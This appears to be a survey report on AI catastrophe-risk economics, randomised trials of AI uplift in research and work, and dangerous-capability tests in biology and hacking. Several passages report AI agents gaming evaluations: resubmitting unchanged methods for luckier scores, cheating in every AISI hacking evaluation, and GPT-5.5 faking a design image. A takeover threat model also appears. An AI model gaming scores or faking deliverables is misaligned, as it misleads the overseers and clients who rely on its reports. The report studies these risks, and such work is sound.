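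The economic case for taking a large risk with AI therefore rests mostly on medical gains. It also assumes that people can't get the same medicine more safely, for example from specialised AI or ordinary research, and that the extra years of life would be about as good as the earlier ones. As Amodei noted, researchers could double the human lifespan without yet knowing that they had, so people might have to take the risk before they could confirm the benefit.

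Jones compares using the AI with never using it, but acknowledges that waiting may be better if it lets people make the AI safer. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) adds growth from other sources and pauses for safety work to the model, both of which weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden found an error in his code in August 2025, and in his corrected calculation a pause is the better choice in some cases.

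### Paying to lower the risk

People can accept a risk and still want to spend a lot of money reducing it, as they do when they drive a car with airbags. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the Covid pandemic as a benchmark. Americans in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think that catastrophic risks from AI over the next decade are at least as large.

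If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of output a year. This is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, so the right amount also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's model, most combinations of assumptions justify spending at least 1% of output a year (roughly $300 billion in the United States), even with no weight on future generations. Dave Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones is considering both misuse and loss of control.

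The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the path to catastrophe into four uncertain steps:

- p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives within the period considered.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the main decisions in society.
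- p₃ is the chance that its aims conflict with human flourishing when it takes over.
- p₄ is the chance that its aims are good at first but it fails to correct them as circumstances change.

The chance of catastrophe is then

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a probability of one half, the probability of doom is about 19%. It is 15% if the AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, with a 10% chance of failure at each of the last two steps. The chance of the best outcome, in which AI runs the economy and keeps serving people, is about 6% in the first case and 65% in the second. Two people who give nearly the same probability of doom can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of the great gains. Growiec and Prettner chose these probabilities as illustrations, and nobody has asked experts to estimate the probability of each step.

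In their model, explosive growth requires AI to take over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The largest gains therefore come only in the scenario that also carries all the risk. This ties benefit to danger much more closely than the observation that useful tools can also do harm, but it holds only if people can't keep control without losing most of the growth. They might lose little speed if they kept a veto over a few important decisions and let AI handle the rest.

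Growiec and Prettner also allow for danger that continues after the takeover, whereas Jones models a single risk at the start. The difference matters for Jones's medical argument. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% but added a 0.5% chance of extinction every year, each person would be about as likely to die in a given year as before.

They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk could not fall to zero. This preference reverses only if utility rises without limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. Their welfare formula counts consumption and humanity's survival but not longer individual lives, which helps explain why they are more cautious than Jones is once he includes better medicine.

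### Bostrom on timing for people now alive

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) centres its argument on longer lives. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, here counting only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, to which some writers compare it.

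He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If d is the risk that superintelligence causes extinction, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − d) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any d below 97%.

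The 97% limit depends heavily on assuming that people value the distant years of a very long life as much as the next few. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it added the full 1,360 years but people discounted future years at 3% a year, a rate Bostrom also tries, the limit would be about 44%.

Bostrom also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many. He takes a γ of 0.26 from research in health economics, far below the values Jones uses for consumption. In the simplest case, this γ implies that someone would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately to double their remaining life. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a 50% chance of death for that gain, and many would presumably refuse at 40% too.

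His main question is when to launch. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but some people die before they can benefit from it. In his basic model, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch superintelligence once the risk falls to 18.6%. At that point, another year of work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about the same share of people would die during the wait and lose their chance of a much longer life.

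| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

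Long waits make sense only if safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 means 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With that lower rate, the same formula implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. Starting from 20%, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, this takes 11 years instead of 8 months. The true wait is somewhat shorter because death rates rise as today's population ages, but still much closer to a decade than to 8 months.

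Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before superintelligence is possible from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use its help. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The risk falls by almost half over the first two periods. The best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

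The rapid improvement at the start of the pause is a guess, and much of the case for hurrying to reach the pause depends on it. Researchers may learn more from the finished system, but a capable system with bad aims might also mislead them. The plan also requires the developer to pause while competitors are close behind. Bostrom recognises this problem and says leading developers are currently only a few months apart.

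Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It could move the work to military projects or less careful countries. Chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Waiting would do less harm if medicine improved without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks a 50-year delay could make sense, because most people alive today would live to see the end of it.

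In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the support for faster AI development in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter predicted that people would quote its calculation as a reason to speed up, even though the calculation sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct or is the one he would endorse all things considered, but that he thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view.

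### Counting future generations

Bostrom had made the case for patience more than twenty years earlier, in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He took an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live as well as people alive now. Delay is bad on this view too, because it postpones a future with vast numbers of people. But extinction would eliminate that future entirely, so even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. For example, if civilisation could last a billion years at a steady level, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

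Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety make a similar argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They accept that AI could bring great benefits, but because extinction is permanent and the benefits can still be had later, they would rather develop it slowly and carefully until the risk is negligible. This argument is stronger for humanity as a whole than for someone who is 85 and won't live to see the benefits.

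In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best time to launch superintelligence depends heavily on whose lives count. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting 8 months maximises the life expectancy of people now alive. If the aim is instead to maximise the chance that humanity survives, individual deaths no longer matter to the timing, and the only reason to hurry is the threat of extinction from other causes. If that threat is 0.1% each year and a successful superintelligence would end it, the best wait is 29 years, by which time the risk from superintelligence has fallen below 1%.

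Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses this kind of reasoning. Binder was surprised to find that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Even when future generations are counted, delay is useful only if it makes AI safer. If the risk from AI never fell, and other dangers would eventually destroy civilisation, waiting would only add to the total risk.

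The discount rate also determines how much the future counts, and its effect depends on what AI provides. If AI brings only wealth, people who care more about the future accept less risk, because they have more to lose and the extra wealth has limited value. When Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (it can be negative because he subtracts the birth rate), the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a γ of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%.

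That last figure is weaker evidence about patience than it seems. With those numbers, r is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts for about eleven times as much. The calculation also assumes that people who refuse the gamble never get longer lives by any other route. Jones offers a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. If people could instead get the same medicine a century later at much less risk, someone who cares about the distant future would wait.

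People also disagree about whether to count people who may never exist. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The commenter added that people now alive care about humanity's future, so a calculation based only on how long they live leaves out something they want. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Both observations can be true, since someone can care about future generations without valuing them as much as people alive today.

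Caution doesn't require giving future people equal weight. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley point out that democratic governments cannot base policy on the argument from future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's estimates of how much to spend on AI safety lead to the same conclusion.

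### Whether the people at risk have agreed

Most people have not been asked whether they accept the risk from superintelligence, whereas surgical patients have usually consented to their operations. The calculations also add everyone's interests together. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people consider these outcomes very different, which could lead them to accept less risk of extinction.

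Even purely selfish people would set different limits on extinction risk, depending on how much they consume. With a γ of 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American, 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much, and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. If AI raised consumption by 10% a year, the poorer person should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, and the richer one only about 0.8%.

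Age has a similar effect in Bostrom's timing formula. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to launch once the risk has fallen to 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it has fallen to 13%. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. But he notes that their actual preferences may differ. A grandmother, for instance, may want her grandchildren to be safe.

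AI developers may have stronger reasons than anyone else to accept the risk, because they could gain profit and fame as well as longer lives. Binder warns that selfish developers would take larger risks than is best for humanity. He adds that sharing safety techniques with them might not reduce the overall risk, since they could be tempted to launch sooner if their system were safer.

When a commenter asked who should decide, Bostrom replied that an analysis of the consequences can inform the choice whoever makes it. He expects the actual process to fall short of full legitimacy. Requiring everyone's consent would avoid imposing the risk on anyone, but would let one healthy, wealthy 20-year-old block a treatment that millions of dying people want. A majority vote would avoid that veto but still expose everyone who voted against the launch to the same chance of death.

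## Controlled trials of what AI adds to intellectual work

In a randomised trial of AI, researchers choose at random who may use it, or for which tasks. With enough people and tasks, the groups differ on average only in whether they had AI, so AI probably caused any difference in their results. This is the most reliable way to measure uplift.

A controlled trial measures AI's effect on a set task. It can't measure how fast a whole field advances, because that also depends on the steps that AI doesn't speed up. A trial also misses projects that people would never have started without AI, and its results go out of date quickly because developers keep releasing better models.

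METR has run randomised trials with programmers. Many other recent tests give an AI the whole task and compare its work with a person's or with a fixed standard. These tests measure what AI can do alone, which may be more or less than it adds to a skilled person's work. They still have an advantage over announcements of AI breakthroughs because the testers fix the tasks and the budget in advance and report failures too.

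One explanation for the uneven results is that AI adds most where people can check an answer cheaply. If an AI can make many attempts and people keep only the good ones, then

cost of one good answer = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose an attempt costs $300 and succeeds 3% of the time. If checking is free, a good answer costs $10,000 on average. If a specialist has to spend $5,000 worth of time checking each attempt, a good answer costs about $177,000. Cheap checking also helps developers train models by automatically rewarding correct answers. If this explanation is right, AI should do best in mathematics and programming, and worst where an expert has to read the result closely.

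### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Checking then takes people almost no effort, even for problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing them, selected 68 conjectures that he considered the most interesting and difficult of those still open in August 2026. A person who resolved any of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access.

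A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, in about 15 hours each. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture by Erdős, but this did not count because it cost $405. The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction.

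Spending more money helped a little. Further, less systematic attempts brought Astra's total to five conjectures, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without resolving any, so easy checking didn't help there because it had no correct answers to check.

Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people and AI systems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 3% score therefore shows what a model could do for $300 in September, and AI's limit was clearly higher. But a list of solved problems doesn't include the number of failed attempts or their cost, so it can't replace the controlled result.

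The test may also understate the models' ability, since an AI can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. In the second round of a separate project, First Proof, four AI systems wrote ordinary proofs for ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Expert referees, who did not know which system had written which proof, passed at least one proof for seven of the ten problems. These problems had short solutions and were probably much easier than Bloom's. In both tests, people had already chosen the questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that choosing the question is often the harder part of mathematical research.

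### AI research with automatic scores

Computers can also score some AI research, though less reliably than they can check a proof. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on such research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8, so the paper is partly a developer's report on its own model.

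The agents had to train small language models out of ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from several public tests, and tried again. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human ideas. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for that long cost about $130, not counting the chips. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so a single idea could cost up to $1,200.

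The comparison favours the agents, because they could see their scores and revise their methods, while the researchers could not. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have found and fixed the problem. The best AI method was the best of roughly 150, so its score probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. They suggest people choose the tests, let AI search for promising methods, and then refine what it finds.

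The evidence that the AI methods work is stronger than the evidence that they beat people. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results depended on having several good tests, because when agents tried to improve their score on only one, the improvement did not carry over to others. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

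Many important questions about AI safety have no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people and AI agents working on these questions could miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research.

### Software development

Programmers can automatically test whether code works, but they also have to judge whether other people can understand and maintain it. METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, measured how much AI helped with this work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

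Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. The plausible range was 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown was probably real. They had expected AI to make them faster, which is a good reason to be cautious about people's own estimates of how much it helps them. But the result applies to early 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones the developers used.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The plausible ranges were 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. Both ranges are consistent with AI having no effect.

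METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose, for example, that nine tasks take ten hours each with or without AI, and a tenth takes two hours with it and 20 without. AI then cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

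Other problems make the result harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster they were. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials, and trials that give everyone the same tasks.

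According to a Macedonian news report, Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, METR also found that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of the company's AI progress, though with many uncertainties. If that is right, AI speeds up work at one leading laboratory far more than METR's trials found for individual programmers. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the models are newer and the laboratory works differently.

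### Professional work that people have to judge

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). The occupations include social workers, editors and compliance officers. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons, and in a later update the best model scored roughly 74%.

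OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This gap doesn't show how either model compares with a person.

AI looks much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects that include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

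When the index launched, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because it costs more to run. The newer models also used better software for controlling a computer, which accounts for some of the improvement since the launch.

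GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, but on only about 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models can produce directly. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require skilled use of design, video or 3D software, which the Center for AI Safety says is one of the things AI agents are worst at.

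Project length doesn't seem to explain the gap. Within the Remote Labor Index, AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. It could finish some digital art in minutes rather than the hours a person would need, but it couldn't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

Neither score measures how much of a profession AI could take over. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that both tests use well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks. In a real job, someone also has to work out what the client needs, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client.

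Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that scores 65% doesn't necessarily save 65% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix its mistakes.

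### Research that specialists have to judge

Some research questions have no score to improve, and only experts can judge the answers. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on two such questions (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data.

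Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for each question, plus money for computing. It reviewed the literature, repaired faults in its computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The human organisers fixed one software bug and extended the deadline, but did none of the research engineering.

The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

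The agents also made poor use of criticism. A separate AI reviewer rejected their drafts through fifteen rounds of revision and found many of the flaws that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing direction.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will arrive slowly, so the result fits their earlier views. But they have released the reviews and detailed records for others to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when they repeated one of the experiments with it.

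Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and the study does not cover the newest models. Kirgis and colleagues also tested agents working almost entirely alone, but pairing a person with an AI is more relevant to the modest claim that AI gives useful help. A researcher who stopped an agent from giving up on a good idea after five hours might have got much more out of the same engineering work.

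### How well cheap checking explains the results

| Test | How people check the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | Lean checks the proof | Best model resolved 2 of 68 conjectures |
| Chen and colleagues | Public tests score the trained model | AI beat the best human idea on 7 of 7 faults |
| METR's second trial | Developers test and review code | Tasks took 4% to 18% less time, but possibly no less |
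| GDPval | Experts compare two pieces of work | Best model won or tied about 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Human judges decide as a client would | Best model succeeded on 15.8% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers review the work | Rejected 2 of 2 papers |

One of the lowest scores came from the work that was easiest to check, because Bloom deliberately chose problems that people had failed to solve. Results therefore do not simply get worse as checking gets harder. Resolving even two of those problems is arguably more impressive than matching a professional on most GDPval tasks.

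The comparison between Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues is more informative, because both used Claude Opus 4.8 for AI research. Agents that received an automatic score about every half hour improved steadily and outperformed experienced researchers' untested ideas, while agents without one failed to produce an acceptable paper in six days. This difference is expected if AI does better where its work is quick and easy to check. But the agents were also held to different human standards, since the conference papers took months of work and the researchers' ideas took at most eight hours.

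The AI reviewer complicates the explanation, because it was easy to run and correctly rejected the drafts, yet the agents still didn't improve them enough. Chen's agents could see whether each change had raised their score, but a list of criticisms doesn't show which new experiment would succeed. Easy checking may therefore help most when it also measures small improvements.

A cheap check also has to be accurate. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI, the AI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. At least 65% of the projects the AI accepted were therefore not good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and anyone who opened the 3D model could see that the two didn't match. An AI may be unable to check this kind of work if it can't use the software well enough to do the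 work itself.

GDPval is the clearest exception, because AI does well on it even though experts have to read and compare the work. Easy checking is evidently not necessary when a task is clear and resembles work that appears often in models' training data. It seems to matter more when AI has to search for something new, which the maximalist case depends on. In that case, large gains could spread to other fields, but only as people develop fast and reliable tests for each one.

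### Fields with little evidence from trials

None of these tests randomly assigned doctors, lawyers, laboratory scientists, economists or historians to work with or without AI, so they provide no good estimate of what AI adds to medicine, law, laboratory science, the social sciences or the humanities.

Some of these fields have tests of AI working alone. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. That comparison doesn't measure whether a lawyer would prepare a case faster or better with AI. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in eleven areas, including law, biology and materials science, and the best model scored 12%. The tasks were deliberately hard, so the low score doesn't rule out large savings on ordinary ones.

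Researchers have run a randomised trial in laboratory biology, but they designed it to measure a danger and tested novices, who may benefit from AI differently from experienced scientists. A trial of scientific progress would also have to last until its experiments finished, and by then the AI models in it could be several generations old.

The humanities are harder to test because specialists often disagree about what counts as good work. Even in AI research, when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A trial in history or philosophy would need many essays, each graded by several judges who don't know which writers used AI. That would be expensive, but without such trials, the claim that AI will transform every intellectual field has much weaker support in history than in mathematics.

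## Controlled tests of dangerous capabilities

Researchers can test dangerous abilities much as they test useful ones, by running randomised trials or by giving an AI a whole task to do alone. To avoid causing real harm, they use safe substitutes, such as a harmless virus or a simulated company network. They also usually switch off the safeguards that make the public version of a model refuse harmful requests, to learn what the model could do for someone who got around those safeguards.

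The best evidence covers biology, hacking and persuasion. All three also have legitimate uses, so the tests can help show whether AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills they would need to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus, and had to work out for themselves how to do each task and which materials to use.

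Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of those without it.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. Their estimate for the whole core sequence was only 1.3, although small gains at each step of a long process could in theory multiply into a large one.

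This weak result counts against the strongest claims on both sides. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. If these models had already given beginners an expert's ability, which is what Amodei worries about, far more than four people should have finished.

The result is equally a problem for the view that AI will soon speed up all of science. Leading models did better than experts on written tests of biology, yet they made at most a modest difference in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. Trained scientists may benefit more from AI, since they already know how to handle cells and can recognise bad advice.

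The trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about a third of the time. The participants used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with the much more capable models of 2026.

Other evidence from 2025 suggested more strongly that AI helps. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a summary from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), AI was already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. Hong and colleagues' detailed records partly support this. People with AI had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks, though few people finished the whole sequence.

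Developers also assess how dangerous their own models are. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

This judgement is compatible with the trial, because a well-resourced group can hire trained scientists, who can use an AI's advice better than novices can. But this danger is different from the one Amodei fears, which is that many more people will gain destructive skills. Few groups are that well resourced, and some of them could already do great harm.

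### Simulated attacks on company networks

Hacking is easier to test realistically, because the whole attack takes place on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and instructs AI models to attack them. One range requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to finish.

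AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, as AISI explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

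These trends are approximate. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the newest models solved almost all of them, so AISI could not tell how much further the models' ability went. AISI also limited how much text the models could process, which kept the results comparable over time but understated what the models could do. But it found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which could make some scores too high.

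AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the time fell from about 43 hours to 15, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

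### What a test without safeguards measures

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Its results therefore may not show the worst a model could do, although people sometimes interpret tests with the safeguards off that way.

| Condition of the test | Effect compared with a real attack using the public model |
|---|---|
| AISI switched the safeguards off | Easier for the AI |
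| No security team watched for intruders | Easier |
| A set-up error gave the AI access to internal systems | Easier |
| No person guided the AI | Harder |
| The AI had a limited budget | Harder |
| The network was small, with no real users or old equipment | Could be either |

AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they did in the test, so the result isn't a true upper bound on their ability. It also measures only one of several factors that determine the danger to the public:

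successful attacks = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share of attacks the AI can complete × share the defenders fail to stop

Suppose 1,000 people try to use AI to attack well-protected companies, 1% of them get past the AI's safeguards, and defenders fail to stop a fifth of the attacks. Two attacks succeed if the AI can always complete them, and none succeed if it never can. In Zero Energy, the share of attacks that AI could complete rose from none to all between one model and the next. If the same happened with real networks, safety would depend entirely on how many people try, how many get past the safeguards, and how many attacks defenders stop.

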